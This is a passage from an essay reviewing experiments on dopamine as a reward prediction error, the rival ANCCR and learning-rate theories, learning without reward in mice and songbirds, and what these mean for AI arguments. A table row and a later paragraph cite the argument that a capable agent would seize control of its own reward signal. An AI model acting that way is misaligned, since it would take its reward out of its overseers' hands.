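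A day later, the light came on without sugar or laser. On the first presentation, the rats whose stimulation had coincided with sugar spent more time at the port than either control group. The effect was short-lived, and averaged over three presentations the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). In other experiments, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with water or withheld it. Rats stimulated when the sugar was due kept returning to the port, though less than before. The next day, with no stimulation, they still reached the port sooner than the controls.

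When the researchers paired the stimulation with one of two equally liked flavours, the rats did not come to prefer that flavour, which suggests that the stimulation had not just made the sugar more attractive. So a burst of dopamine at the time of reward can cause an animal to learn about the cues that came before. This is much better evidence than was available in the 1990s, but it doesn't establish that natural bursts are TD errors, because in several other theories dopamine also promotes learning when reward arrives.

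Evidence for TD learning in particular has to involve the dopamine bursts at cues, because those bursts come from the change between successive predictions. Maes and colleagues (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, suppressed dopamine activity at the start of a cue that already predicted reward. This prevented second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about a new cue because it precedes the old one. It did not prevent blocking, in which an animal fails to learn about a new cue presented together with one that already predicts the reward. If the burst had carried the reward prediction itself, suppressing it should have made the reward surprising again, and the animals should have learned about the added cue. Together, the two results suggest that the burst at a cue acts as a prediction error.

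What the animal learns from such an error is less certain. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, stimulated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events follow which. In three experiments, the rats connected the cues before the stimulation with whatever came next, whether it was food or another neutral cue, but the cues themselves didn't become valuable to the rats. In simple TD learning, the error only changes how much reward a cue predicts, and that single value can't record which event follows the cue.

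### Looking backwards from a reward

Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, has proposed a different role for dopamine. A TD learner uses a cue to predict the reward that might follow. An animal could instead wait until something important happens and then search its memory for what came before. This could take much less effort, because an animal's surroundings contain many sights and sounds but few rewards.

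In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong, Taylor and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called ANCCR, short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. Each cue leaves a memory trace that fades with time. The animal keeps one running average of the trace's strength at moments when reward arrives, and another of its strength at all moments. If these averages are 0.8 and 0.1, the difference of 0.7 means that the cue comes before rewards far more often than chance would explain. If both were 0.1, the cue would be unrelated to reward.

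To act on this, the animal has to convert a fact about the past into a prediction, which it can do with Bayes' rule:

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue preceded reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If an hour contains 100 cues and 10 rewards, and a cue comes before every reward, the predicted chance of reward after a cue is 1 × 10/100, or 10 per cent. On this theory, a dopamine burst marks an event whose causes are worth learning. Sugar is such an event from the start, and a cue becomes one once the animal has learned that it leads to sugar. The theory therefore fits the classic recordings, in which the neurons come to respond to the light that precedes juice. In simulations, ANCCR also reproduced blocking and the effect that Steinberg and colleagues found.

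Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, where the case for prediction errors was strongest. They used eight mice in the first two tests below and mostly seven in the cue experiments.

| What the mice experienced | If dopamine is a TD error | If dopamine follows ANCCR | Result |
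| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their first drops of sugar water, at random times | Response starts high, then declines slightly | Response starts low and rises | Rose in every mouse |
| A longer wait than usual before a drop | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| The delay from cue to sugar grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
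| The cue repeats before the sugar for the first cue has come | A dip | A smaller burst | A smaller burst |
| One cue leads to a second and then sugar, with dopamine suppressed from the second cue until the sugar | No learned response to the first cue | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

The first result is the hardest for the standard theory to explain, because the first drop of sugar should be at least as surprising as any later one. The mice licked eagerly from the start, so they didn't need time to learn that sugar was good. The last result seems to contradict Maes and colleagues' finding, but the experiments had different designs. Jeong and colleagues ended each sequence with sugar, so the mice could look back from a reward to the cues before it, whereas second-order conditioning usually pairs cues without giving a reward.

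Studies also conflict on whether the prediction error moves gradually backwards from reward to cue over many trials, as it did in the 1996 simulation. Jeong and colleagues saw no such movement, but Amo and colleagues had reported it in mice earlier in 2022.

A TD learner's predictions depend on how it divides its experience into states, and nobody knows which states a mouse uses. Jeong and colleagues tested the usual assumptions about these states and acknowledge that they can't exclude every other possibility. They consider the theory's freedom to adopt any set of states a fault, because it makes the theory hard to refute.

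### How a TD learner can answer

Supporters of prediction errors have used that freedom. In one of the eleven tests, the cue still led to sugar every time, but the mice also got free sugar between trials, and their dopamine response to the cue fell quickly. TD learning predicts no change if the learner's states cover only the time from cue to sugar. But if waiting between trials is also a state, it can have its own value. With no discounting, the error when the cue appears is then the cue's value minus the value of waiting. If free sugar raised the value of waiting from 0 to 0.6, the error for a cue worth 1 would fall from 1 to 0.4.

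In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian and colleagues (2025) examined this case further by giving mice extra rewards, either without warning or after a different cue. The unannounced rewards reduced both the licking and the dopamine response to the original cue, while the announced ones changed neither. They found that ANCCR couldn't account for this difference, but TD learning could if it represented the time between trials suitably. They also trained recurrent neural networks by TD learning, and the networks developed much the same representation without anyone designing it. This partly answers the complaint about freedom in choosing states, because the states came from training.

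Another dispute concerns ramps, which are gradual rises in dopamine as an animal approaches a reward. A fully trained TD learner has no error between cue and reward, so a ramp looks like a signal of value, which grows as the reward gets closer. In *A Unified Framework for Dopamine Signals across Timescales*, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether dopamine tracks value or the change in value by moving mice through a virtual scene towards a reward and sometimes teleporting them ahead. If dopamine tracked value, it should have risen to a higher level at the jump and stayed there. Instead it spiked at the jump, as a signal of change in value should.

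A prediction error can ramp if value climbs steeply enough. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an animal passes through places worth 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The errors between them are 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17, then 0.24, then 0.30. Ordinary TD learning would gradually remove these errors by correcting the values, so the explanation also needs a reason for them to persist. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, from Namboodiri's group, reports that ramps appear only when the gaps between trials are short compared with the trials themselves, so seeing the reward approach is not enough to produce a ramp.

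In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman and colleagues (2024) think that the original theory is probably too simple, but that a more general idea of prediction error can explain ramps, responses to sensations and movements, and dopamine's influence on choice. They also accept that some findings seem to need a fundamentally different explanation. A 2026 review, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, still calls the 1997 recordings compelling evidence.

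### Fewer rewards, faster learning

Namboodiri's group has since moved the argument to how much an animal should learn from each reward, which TD learning leaves open. In the TD equations, the modeller picks the learning rate, α. In ANCCR, the animal updates its memory of what precedes reward only when a reward comes, so to take account of the same stretch of the past, it must learn more from each reward when rewards are rare. An animal that learns from roughly the last hour should give each reward a weight of about 1/60 if it gets 60 an hour, and about 1/6 if it gets 6.

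In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in mice that heard a short tone before each drop of sugar water. The groups of mice differed only in the time between trials. The last column below is that time multiplied by the number of trials the mice took to learn.

| Gap between trials | Trials before the mice had learned | Total time spent in gaps |
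| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When rewards were 30 seconds to 10 minutes apart, the mice took about the same total time to learn, however many rewards they got. Removing nine tenths of the trials made no difference. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule and emerged before the mice began to lick in anticipation. The rule failed at a gap of an hour, where it predicted learning in 1.3 trials.

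Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for why mice learned faster per trial when the gaps between trials were long. Mice that got only six trials a day at one-minute gaps learned no faster per trial than mice that got fifty, so being less full or better rested doesn't explain the difference. Extra tones between the trials didn't slow learning. Drops of chocolate milk between the trials slowed it only slightly, which suggests that learning speed depends mainly on the gap between rewards of the same kind.

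The researchers then fitted three models to the behaviour and scored them, with lower scores being better. ANCCR scored 347 and the best TD model 446. A TD model with the spacing rule added by hand scored 353, which removed most of the difference, but it still learned too slowly at long gaps and gave the wrong final dopamine response. The result is therefore strong evidence against TD learning with a fixed learning rate, but much weaker evidence against prediction errors.

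A second 2026 experiment is harder for TD learning to explain. Animals that stop responding to a cue because reward no longer follows it usually relearn very quickly when the reward returns, so the old memory must have survived. According to ANCCR, it survives because the animal updates it only at rewards, so to erase it an experimenter would have to give rewards that the cue doesn't precede.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar half the time. One group then heard tone A without sugar until they stopped responding. A second group heard the same trials mixed with others in which tone B still led to sugar. When tone A later led to sugar again, the first group relearned within a few trials. The second group took as long as they had the first time, and 40 per cent never relearned.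 When the researchers suppressed dopamine for five seconds after each reward on the tone B trials, the memory of tone A survived.

Prediction-error theorists usually explain surviving memories by supposing that the animal infers a hidden change of situation and stores a separate set of predictions for each situation. One model of this kind could explain why mixing the trials erased the memory, so Jeong and colleagues kept the two kinds of trial apart for a third group. These mice heard only unrewarded tone A for five days, as the first group had, and only tone B on later days. If they had inferred a new situation, their memory of tone A should have been safely stored before tone B began, but they still lost it. The recurrent networks that Qian and colleagues had used to defend TD learning also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

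Most of the evidence for ANCCR comes from the laboratory that invented it, and its supporters and critics have mostly tested each other's models rather than repeating each other's experiments. The division into camps has exceptions, such as Patricia Janak, who was senior author of the 2013 stimulation experiment and a co-author of the paper on memory erasure.

### A learning rate instead of an error

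Namboodiri's theory keeps the assumption that animals learn what predicts reward. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, question that too. They think that mice in these experiments mainly improve their policy directly, by learning to collect water faster. In their model,

change in policy = β × performance error × recent activity

The performance error reflects how fast the mouse collected the water compared with what it could expect. Dopamine sets the rate β, which determines how much the mouse learns from the trial. The model belongs to the REINFORCE family that Turner used for his argument about reward. In his version of the equation, dopamine would correspond to α, the learning rate, rather than R, the reward.

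The first piece of evidence is a correlation in nine mice. Those with the largest dopamine responses to early rewards collected water more slowly hundreds of trials later. If a larger dopamine response produced more learning about reward, one would expect them to collect it faster.

The main test used stimulation that roughly doubled the natural dopamine response. A mouse that licks just before the water comes is already performing nearly as well as it can, so chance variation mostly makes it slower than expected, and its performance error tends to be negative. A mouse that hasn't licked is performing badly, so chance variation mostly improves its performance, and the error tends to be positive. If dopamine sets the learning rate, β, more dopamine on trials with early licking should magnify the negative errors and make the mouse lick less. For example, an error of −0.1 changes the policy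 by −0.1 when β is 1 and by −0.2 when β is 2. More dopamine on trials without early licking should make the mouse lick more. If dopamine instead rewarded whatever the mouse had just done, both effects should be reversed.

The mice behaved as the learning-rate theory predicts. Five mice that got extra dopamine after early licking ended up licking less in anticipation than six mice that got it after not licking. Every error-signal model that Coddington and colleagues simulated predicted the wrong direction for at least one group.

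The same researchers found that the effect of dopamine stimulation depends on its size. They paired a flash of light with stimulation for about 750 trials. In ten mice, stimulation close to the size of a natural reward response produced no dopamine response to the flash. In seven others, stimulation about four times stronger did produce one. Large stimulation also reversed the result of the licking experiment. Natural bursts at reward last 0.2 seconds or less, but Steinberg and colleagues had stimulated their rats for a full second, so the rats may have learned from a signal far larger than any the brain produces naturally.

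Coddington and colleagues worked with small groups of mice and inferred the performance error from the animals' behaviour. If dopamine only sets the size of each update, some other signal in the brain has to set its direction. Their results also leave room for the older theory, because very large dopamine signals behaved like prediction errors. They compare this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned a policy and a value function in parallel.

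### A prediction error about actions

Dopamine may also have different functions in different brain regions. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in the accumbens and elsewhere tracks prediction errors about neutral cues as well as rewards. The tail of the striatum, at the back of the region that receives most of the brain's dopamine, seems to get a signal unrelated to reward.

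In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues describe mice that had to go left or right depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and hardly responded to the reward. The response to movement shrank as the mouse learned. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, although the movement was the same.

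The researchers interpret this as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it expected to take that action. If a mouse goes left after a tone that has led it to go left half the time, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left 90 per cent of the time, the error is 0.1. The signal strengthens the link between the sound and the action, so the mouse becomes more likely to repeat that action. When the researchers stimulated dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices, a preference for one side built up over the session, but the mice didn't seek out the stimulation for its own sake.

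In simulations, a learner with only this signal chose at random throughout. A learner that combined it with a reward prediction error learned faster than one with the reward error alone, because the added signal consolidated choices that reward had already made common. Consistent with this, switching off neurons in the tail had no significant effect on mice early in training, but it did once they were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time.

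This adds to the reward theory more than it competes with it. Greenstreet and colleagues also recorded from the ventral striatum in the same task, and dopamine there behaved much like a reward prediction error, rising for rewards and dipping when expected rewards didn't come. The ventral striatum includes the accumbens, where Jeong and colleagues found the opposite. Both groups used the same type of fluorescent dopamine sensor, so the disagreement probably comes from the tasks and models rather than the instruments.

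### What the AI arguments need

DeepMind's argument from validation depends on dopamine signalling a TD error in particular. Hassabis and colleagues reasoned that an algorithm the brain uses is a plausible part of a general intelligence, which supports TD learning only if the brain uses TD learning. The same reasoning would support machines that search backwards for the causes of reward if ANCCR is right, or direct policy learning with a changing learning rate if Coddington and colleagues are right. In either case, the studies of distributional RL would need a new interpretation, because they treat each neuron's response as a prediction error.

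Other arguments ask for less.

| Argument | What it needs from the neuroscience | If dopamine isn't a TD error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TD learning is a plausible part of general intelligence (Hassabis and colleagues) | The brain computes TD errors | It loses its main neural evidence |
| Reward is enough for intelligence (Silver and colleagues) | Nothing about dopamine | No change |
| Reward shapes values without becoming their target (Turner and Pope) | Some signal that depends on reward and strengthens what led to it | It survives, with different details |
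| A capable agent will seize control of its reward (Cohen and colleagues) | Nothing about dopamine | No change |
| AI safety depends on the reward function (Byrnes) | Innate circuits that decide what counts as rewarding | It survives, but his learned predictors need revision |

Shard theory's explanation of why values settle down is one detail that would change if dopamine didn't signal reward prediction error. If learning stops when a child fully expects the juice, dopamine neurons must stop responding to expected rewards. But in Coddington and colleagues' mice, the dopamine response to water didn't decline significantly over 800 trials. Learning could still slow down in their theory, because performance errors shrink as behaviour improves. Action prediction errors would help shard theorists more directly, because they let behaviour that reward created continue without it, though a habit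 of turning left is much simpler than caring about a friend.

If ANCCR is right, the animal evidence is somewhat closer to Cohen's argument, because an ANCCR learner and Cohen's agent both try to work out what causes their reward. But the mice looked for causes of sugar among the sounds they had heard, while Cohen's agent looks for the cause of the reward signal itself, which no mouse in these experiments could observe.

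One experiment that could distinguish the theories more clearly would repeat the 2013 blocking test with stimulation matched to a natural reward response, while measuring dopamine release. If dopamine is an error signal, the rats should still learn about the light. If it sets a learning rate, they should learn little, because well-trained rats make few performance errors for the extra dopamine to amplify.

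To decide between TD learning and ANCCR, researchers would have to fix a TD learner's states before seeing the animals' data. They could train recurrent networks on a new task, publish both theories' predictions, and have a laboratory with no stake in either theory run the experiment. The version with tone A and tone B on separate days would be a good choice, because the rewards that are supposed to erase the memory come more than two days after the mice stop responding to tone A.

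## How much of the brain's learning reward drives

TD learning, ANCCR and the learning-rate theory all try to explain how an animal learns from reward, but they don't address how much it learns without reward. LeCun and Hinton argued from the amount of information involved that most learning must come from something other than reward. Experimenters can test this more directly by taking the reward away.

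### Mazes without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze, once a day for 17 days. The groups differed only in when they found food at the end of the maze.

| Group | Days 1 to 10 | Days 11 to 17 | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always fed | Food | Food | Fell steadily |
| Never fed | No food | No food | Fell slightly |
| Fed late | No food | Food | Fell slightly at first, then dropped sharply on day 12 |

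According to Macmillan's textbook summary, *Latent learning of a maze*, rats that first found food in the maze on day 11 did as well the next day as rats that had found it every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the first group had been learning the layout all along but didn't use what they knew until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

Simple TD learning cannot easily explain the speed of the change, because it moves value back only one place per run. In a maze with ten junctions, the first junction would have no value until the tenth feeding. Some versions of the algorithm keep a fading trace of recent places and can spread the reward back in a single run, but they also credit any wrong turns the rat took. A rat that already knows how the places connect can work out a route after finding food once.

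Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to the common claims that these experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary for learning and that only a mental map can explain the results. Leaving out the food doesn't necessarily remove every reward. A rat may find it rewarding to explore or to be lifted out of the maze at the end, which could explain why even the never-fed rats improved a little. But ten days of such rewards hadn't made the rats run efficiently, so they don't easily explain why one meal did.

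### Leaves and circles

Tolman and Honzik could only infer learning from behaviour. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, looked for it in the brain. Their mice ran on a floating ball while screens showed them virtual corridors four metres long. Part of a photograph of leaves covered the walls of one corridor, and part of a photograph of circles covered the walls of the other. (Some mice saw rocks and bricks.)

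Mice in the task group could get water in only one of the corridors, after a sound that came at a random point. After about two weeks, they licked in anticipation in that corridor but not in the other. A second group, which wasn't thirsty, ran through the same corridors for a similar time but never got water in them. A third group saw only striped gratings.

Before and after this experience, the researchers recorded between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at once across the visual cortex. They measured how well each neuron distinguished the two corridors with

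d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁/2 + σ₂/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in each corridor, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how much its activity varied. A neuron that averages 5 among the leaves and 4 among the circles, with a standard deviation of 2 in each, has a d′ of 1/2 = 0.5. Zhong and colleagues counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

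Many more neurons became selective in the medial visual areas, which lie towards the midline of the brain, both in the task mice and in the mice that never got water. This didn't happen in the mice that saw gratings, so time spent running through virtual corridors wasn't enough to cause the change. In the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, the share of selective neurons hardly changed in either of the first two groups.

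A later stage of the experiment strengthens the case. The researchers added a corridor with a different part of the leaf photograph on its walls and no water. The task mice licked there at first but had stopped after about another week of training. Meanwhile, medial neurons came to distinguish the two leaf corridors in both the task mice and the unrewarded mice. The difference between the corridors had no consequences for the unrewarded mice, so a need to know which leaves meant water can't explain the change in them.

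Reward did have one effect of its own. Towards the front of the visual cortex, the task mice, but not the unrewarded mice, developed neurons whose activity built up in the rewarded corridor and dropped when the water arrived. The build-up began several seconds before the first lick. In the new leaf corridor, it was stronger on runs when the mouse licked than when it didn't. These neurons therefore seem to signal an expectation of water.

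### Did the unrewarded learning help?

Zhong and colleagues then trained 23 other mice on a simpler version of the task. Eleven had first spent ten days running past the textures without reward, seven had spent ten days running past gratings, and five had done neither. On the first day of training, water came automatically in the rewarded corridor. On the other four days, the mice had to lick for it.

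The mice that already knew the textures generally learned faster. One of them licked in both corridors at the start of a session but stopped licking in the wrong one after about ten trials. The table gives p-values for the differences between the groups. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups were really alike.

| Comparison | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
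| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textures against no experience | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Gratings against no experience | 0.008 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Textures against gratings | 0.54 | 0.035 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.98 |

On day 1, both experienced groups differed from the inexperienced mice but not from each other, so familiarity with virtual corridors may explain the whole difference. The benefit of having seen the right textures appears only on day 2, with a p-value of 0.035 and no correction for the number of comparisons. By day 5, all three groups did well. The behavioural result is promising but weak, and the recordings are much better evidence.

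The recordings support LeCun's side of the argument. Even if the mice enjoyed running, they ran in both corridors, so that pleasure couldn't have trained their neurons to distinguish the leaves. However, Zhong and colleagues recorded only from the cortex, where one would most expect such support, and not from the striatum, where reward should matter most. They also use "unsupervised" for any learning without task feedback, and leave open for future work whether the mice learned by anything like engineers' self-supervised methods.

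### Networks that resemble the visual cortex

One way to approach that question is to train artificial networks by self-supervised learning and see whether they come to respond as neurons do. Zhuang and colleagues did this in 2021, using recordings from single neurons in monkeys. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* describes their findings and reports similar results for the human brain.

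Zhuang and colleagues' best networks used contrastive learning, which needs no labels. The network learns to respond similarly to altered copies of one picture, such as cropped or recoloured copies, and differently to other pictures. These networks predicted neurons' responses as well as networks trained on labelled objects did, both in early visual areas and in the inferior temporal cortex, a later area important for recognizing objects. They also did better than a network trained to predict the next frame of a video. This counts against LeCun's original calculation, which was based on the pixels in the next frame, but fits his later view that a machine should predict abstract summaries. When Zhuang and colleagues used video from cameras on babies' heads, the match with the neurons was weaker, but most of it remained.

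Newer tests extend the result to other animals and other features of the cortex. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that a contrastive network is the most accurate model of the mouse's visual system. In mice, unlike in monkeys, a network's skill at recognizing objects didn't predict how well it matched the neurons. In people, some regions of the visual cortex respond mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network that developed such preferences from unlabeled pictures, without having them built in.

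A good match between a network and the cortex doesn't show how the cortex came to respond as it does. According to *STSBench*, networks trained on labelled objects also predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex very well, yet no infant gets millions of labels. Different kinds of training can produce similar responses, perhaps because the pictures favour certain solutions. Conclusions have also changed as networks improved. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 models and reached the conclusion in its title, which later work has overturned.

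Another limitation is that these comparisons are mainly between self-supervised learning and learning from labels, and a label isn't a reward. The results suggest that a visual cortex could develop without labels, but they don't test whether it could develop without dopamine.

### Surprises that aren't about reward

All this fits fairly well with Doya's scheme, in which the cortex learns from its input and the basal ganglia learn from reward. The behaviour of dopamine neurons fits the scheme less well.

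Suppose a rat likes two flavours equally, expects one and gets the other. If each is worth 1, the reward prediction error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so dopamine neurons should not react. In 2017 Takahashi and colleagues reported that they do. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, found the effect again in rats. Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area fired more after a change of flavour, as well as after extra drops. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, argue that groups of these neurons also signal what the surprise was. If they are right, dopamine gives the brain more information than the single number in the 1997 theory.

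Sensory preconditioning begins without any reward, so it avoids the concern that an unexpected flavour might be briefly more exciting and the error might therefore still reflect value. A rat repeatedly experiences cue A followed by cue B, and cue C followed by cue D. Later, B comes with food and D doesn't. If the rat then checks the food port more during A than during C, it must have learned in the first stage that A leads to B.

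Costa and colleagues measured dopamine release in two parts of the striatum in 14 rats during that first stage. At the start, all four cues produced similar peaks of dopamine. Over 12 trials, the peaks for B and D shrank faster than the peaks for A and C. An error in predicting the cues would produce this pattern, because A predicts B but nothing predicts A.

A second group of five rats showed that familiarity can't explain the difference. After these rats had learned the pairs, the researchers reversed the order, so that B came before A and D before C. The response to B and D returned immediately, although the rats had experienced those cues many times. In six more rats, the researchers swapped the pairings so that A led to D and C led to B, and the responses to B and D also returned. The rats' dopamine response therefore depended on which cue they expected.

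Such cues don't seem to acquire hidden value later, either. Rats will work to switch on a cue that has become rewarding in itself. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) found that rats worked for a cue that had been paired with reward, and for a cue that had preceded an already valuable one. They didn't work for a cue like A, which they had learned to link to B before B had any value.

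Dopamine may also help cause this kind of learning. A rat's response to A in the final test grows over the first several pairings of A and B but declines if the pairings continue, and it is weaker after 48 pairings than after the usual 12. After many pairings, then, faster learning of the link between A and B should weaken the response, while added value should strengthen it. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, stimulating dopamine neurons during the pairings sped up this overlearning and added no value.

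Drug experiments give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) gave rats dopamine-blocking drugs before pairing the cues, and the rats learned less about the link between them. But the drugs act for much longer than a burst of dopamine lasts, so learning about neutral cues may just need some dopamine in the background, a possibility Costa and colleagues also consider.

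If dopamine carries prediction errors about neutral events, or about actions as Greenstreet and colleagues found, then learning that needs dopamine may not need reward. Learning about reward also depends on learning that happens without it. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes recordings from rats that had learned to link cue A with cue B when there was no reward. Because of that link, their dopamine neurons responded to A after B had been paired with food, although A itself never had.

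### Birds that reward themselves

A young zebra finch gets no food for singing well. It memorizes an adult's song by about 35 days of age, then practises until its own song settles at around 90 days. *Correctness is its own reward* argues that a learner like this must construct an internal reward function to judge its own attempts.

In 2016, Gadagkar and colleagues found a signal of this sort in adult finches. They distorted how some syllables sounded to the birds, so that the birds seemed to have sung them badly. Dopamine neurons that send fibres to Area X, the part of the basal ganglia that deals with song, fired less after a distorted syllable and more after an undistorted one.

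In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (2025), Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues measured dopamine in Area X as six young male birds, between 61 and 100 days old, refined 25 syllables in ordinary practice. They scored each attempt by how close it came to the bird's eventual adult version of the syllable, compared with the previous 11 attempts. Dopamine rose significantly after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25.

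This signal is a prediction error because it compares each attempt with recent ones. If an attempt scores 0.7 for closeness to the adult song and recent attempts averaged 0.6, the error is +0.1. Weeks later, when the average has reached 0.9, the same attempt gives an error of −0.2. A signal that compared each attempt only with the target would be the same on both days. Kasdin and colleagues found that dopamine increased with the quality of the present attempt and decreased with the quality of earlier ones, as a prediction error should. Over the next several hundred attempts, the song also tended to move in the direction that had come with more dopamine. An *Author correction* later reported that a file conversion fault had affected 15.9 per cent of the audio data, but the conclusions held in a new analysis.

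These are correlations, and Kasdin and colleagues say that experimenters still need to suppress or stimulate dopamine at particular syllables in young birds. The evidence of cause and effect comes from adults. In earlier experiments that Kasdin and colleagues cite, birds raised the pitch of a syllable when researchers activated dopamine fibres in Area X after high-pitched versions of it. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, inhibited dopamine signalling at the start of song sequences, and the birds' songs gradually and severely deteriorated. Some of these effects may not come from an error signal, because *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* suggests that dopamine may also affect how much effort a bird makes.

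The way a songbird evaluates its song is surprisingly separate from its other likes and dislikes. According to *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, fewer than 15 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area send fibres to the song system, and those were the ones that carried the error signal for song. Noise excited many of the other dopamine neurons in the area. Birds changed their syllables to avoid bursts of noise, yet they preferred places where they heard it. Byrnes's bird, which has one reward for its notes and another for how it spends its day, is therefore a reasonable description of a real one.

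Song learning is hard to assign to either side of the argument. The finch seems to practise by reinforcement learning, with an error signal much like the one for juice rewards. But it judges its song against a standard it learned by listening to an adult, which requires no reward. An internal target can therefore take the place of a reward even when the animal has learned that target.

### Why no single percentage answers the question

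LeCun's cake invites people to ask what share of learning is due to reward. The answer depends on what they count.

| What one counts | Reward's apparent share | Why the count is incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connections that change | Small in the visual cortex, probably much larger in the striatum | Nobody has counted them across the whole brain |
| Information received | Tiny, at perhaps 30 bits a second against a million from the senses | Most sensory input leaves no lasting trace |
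| Change in behaviour | Sometimes very large, as when one meal transformed the late-fed rats | The meal had this effect because the rats already knew the maze |

Even a perfect count of one kind of learning wouldn't establish its share of the total, because each kind increases the other's effect. Suppose a rat makes 10 errors in a maze if it has neither explored nor found food there, 9 after exploring, 9 after a single meal, and 3 after both. Exploring prevents 6 errors in a rat that has had the meal, and the meal prevents 6 in a rat that has explored, but together they prevent only 7. Measured this way, each accounts for six-sevenths of the reduction, or 86 per cent, and the two shares add up to 171 per cent.

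The same thing happens at a single connection in Doya's scheme, where nothing changes without both a reward error and activity from the cortex.

Experiments can answer narrower questions, such as how many rewarded trials a period of unrewarded experience can replace. Experimenters could give groups of mice 0, 2, 5 or 10 days among the textures, with matching groups among gratings, and count the rewarded trials each group needs to learn the task. If mice needed 200 trials after ten days of gratings but 120 after ten days of textures, experience with the textures would have replaced 80 rewarded trials. That figure would apply only to that task, but similar figures for mazes, sounds and movements would be more informative than one estimate for the whole brain.

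Another experiment would repeat the unrewarded part of Zhong and colleagues' study while suppressing the mice's dopamine neurons. If medial neurons still learned to distinguish the corridors, that learning would need neither reward nor bursts of dopamine. If they didn't, dopamine would play a part in learning that reward doesn't drive, as the preconditioning experiments suggest. Researchers could also train artificial networks on the same corridors with different learning rules, and compare them with the mice day by day instead of only at the end. A network that learned only from water rewards would never learn to distinguish two leaf corridors that both lacked water.

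The most revealing test in songbirds would be to stimulate dopamine in a young finch whenever a syllable moved away from the adult song it had memorized. If dopamine teaches the syllable, the bird should grow up singing it wrong. If the bird still learned to sing it correctly, it would have to be correcting itself in some other way.

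## What a finding about brains can show about machines

Even if dopamine neurons in a monkey's midbrain signal TD errors, drawing a conclusion about AI from this requires a further argument. People who cite the finding draw at least four different conclusions from it.

| Conclusion | What it means | What the dopamine finding contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RL is biologically plausible | Neurons could run such an algorithm | Direct evidence |
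| RL is useful | It helps a machine gain abilities that matter for general intelligence | Some evidence, though engineers can test this themselves |
| RL is necessary | No machine could be generally intelligent without it | Very little |
| RL is sufficient | With enough experience and computing power, it would produce general intelligence | Almost nothing |

If the brain runs TD learning, then neurons can run it, so the finding almost directly supports the algorithm's biological plausibility. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm is useful in machines. Natural selection presumably kept the dopamine system because it helped animals, but engineers work under different limits and may do better by departing from biology. For example, convolutional networks, for years the standard programs for recognizing images, have a layout based on recordings from the visual cortex. Their designers made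 every detector in a layer a copy of the others, moved to a different part of the image, although the recorded cells varied considerably in shape and size. This unrealistic assumption greatly reduced how much the networks had to learn.

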